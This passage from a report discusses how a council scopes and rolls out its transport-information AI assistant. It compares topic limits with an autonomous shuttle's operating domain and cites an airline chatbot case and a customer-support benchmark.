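4. After a person approves it, the new list runs in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect on users.
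5. It then takes effect for a limited share of traffic, and the old list stays ready in case of trouble.

Logs can show demand for a new task, but not whether the assistant can do it. If 60 passengers a month ask about lost property, adding "lost property" to the list would only stop the refusals. The assistant would also need access to the lost-property records, and the council would have to test its answers.

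### How closely a scope resembles an ODD

The council's limits on users, data sources and refunds work much like ODD attributes, because ordinary software can check them.

The shuttle's makers can check a rain limit with a second gauge, but no instrument can check a subject-matter limit such as "about the shuttle". In practice, a learned model determines where that boundary lies, so replacing the model can move the boundary even if nobody edits the scope. The shuttle also needs a learned model to recognise closed lanes, so it has a similar problem there.

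An answer can be on topic and still be wrong. If the council's assistant correctly answers 95% of the in-scope requests it accepts, it gives about 475 wrong answers a month, almost 16 times the number of off-topic requests it accepts. Lei and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had been answering a question about the airline's own fares, so restricting its scope would not have prevented the mistake.

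Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, measured this gap on 500 customer-support tasks. GPT-5.4, the best of 17 models, averaged 4.68 out of 5 for respecting its limits but passed only 45% of the tasks, even though a justified refusal or transfer to a person could count as a pass. The five automated judges disagreed considerably, giving pass rates from 34% to 59%. For timetable questions, the council can check each answer against the timetable instead of relying on such judges.
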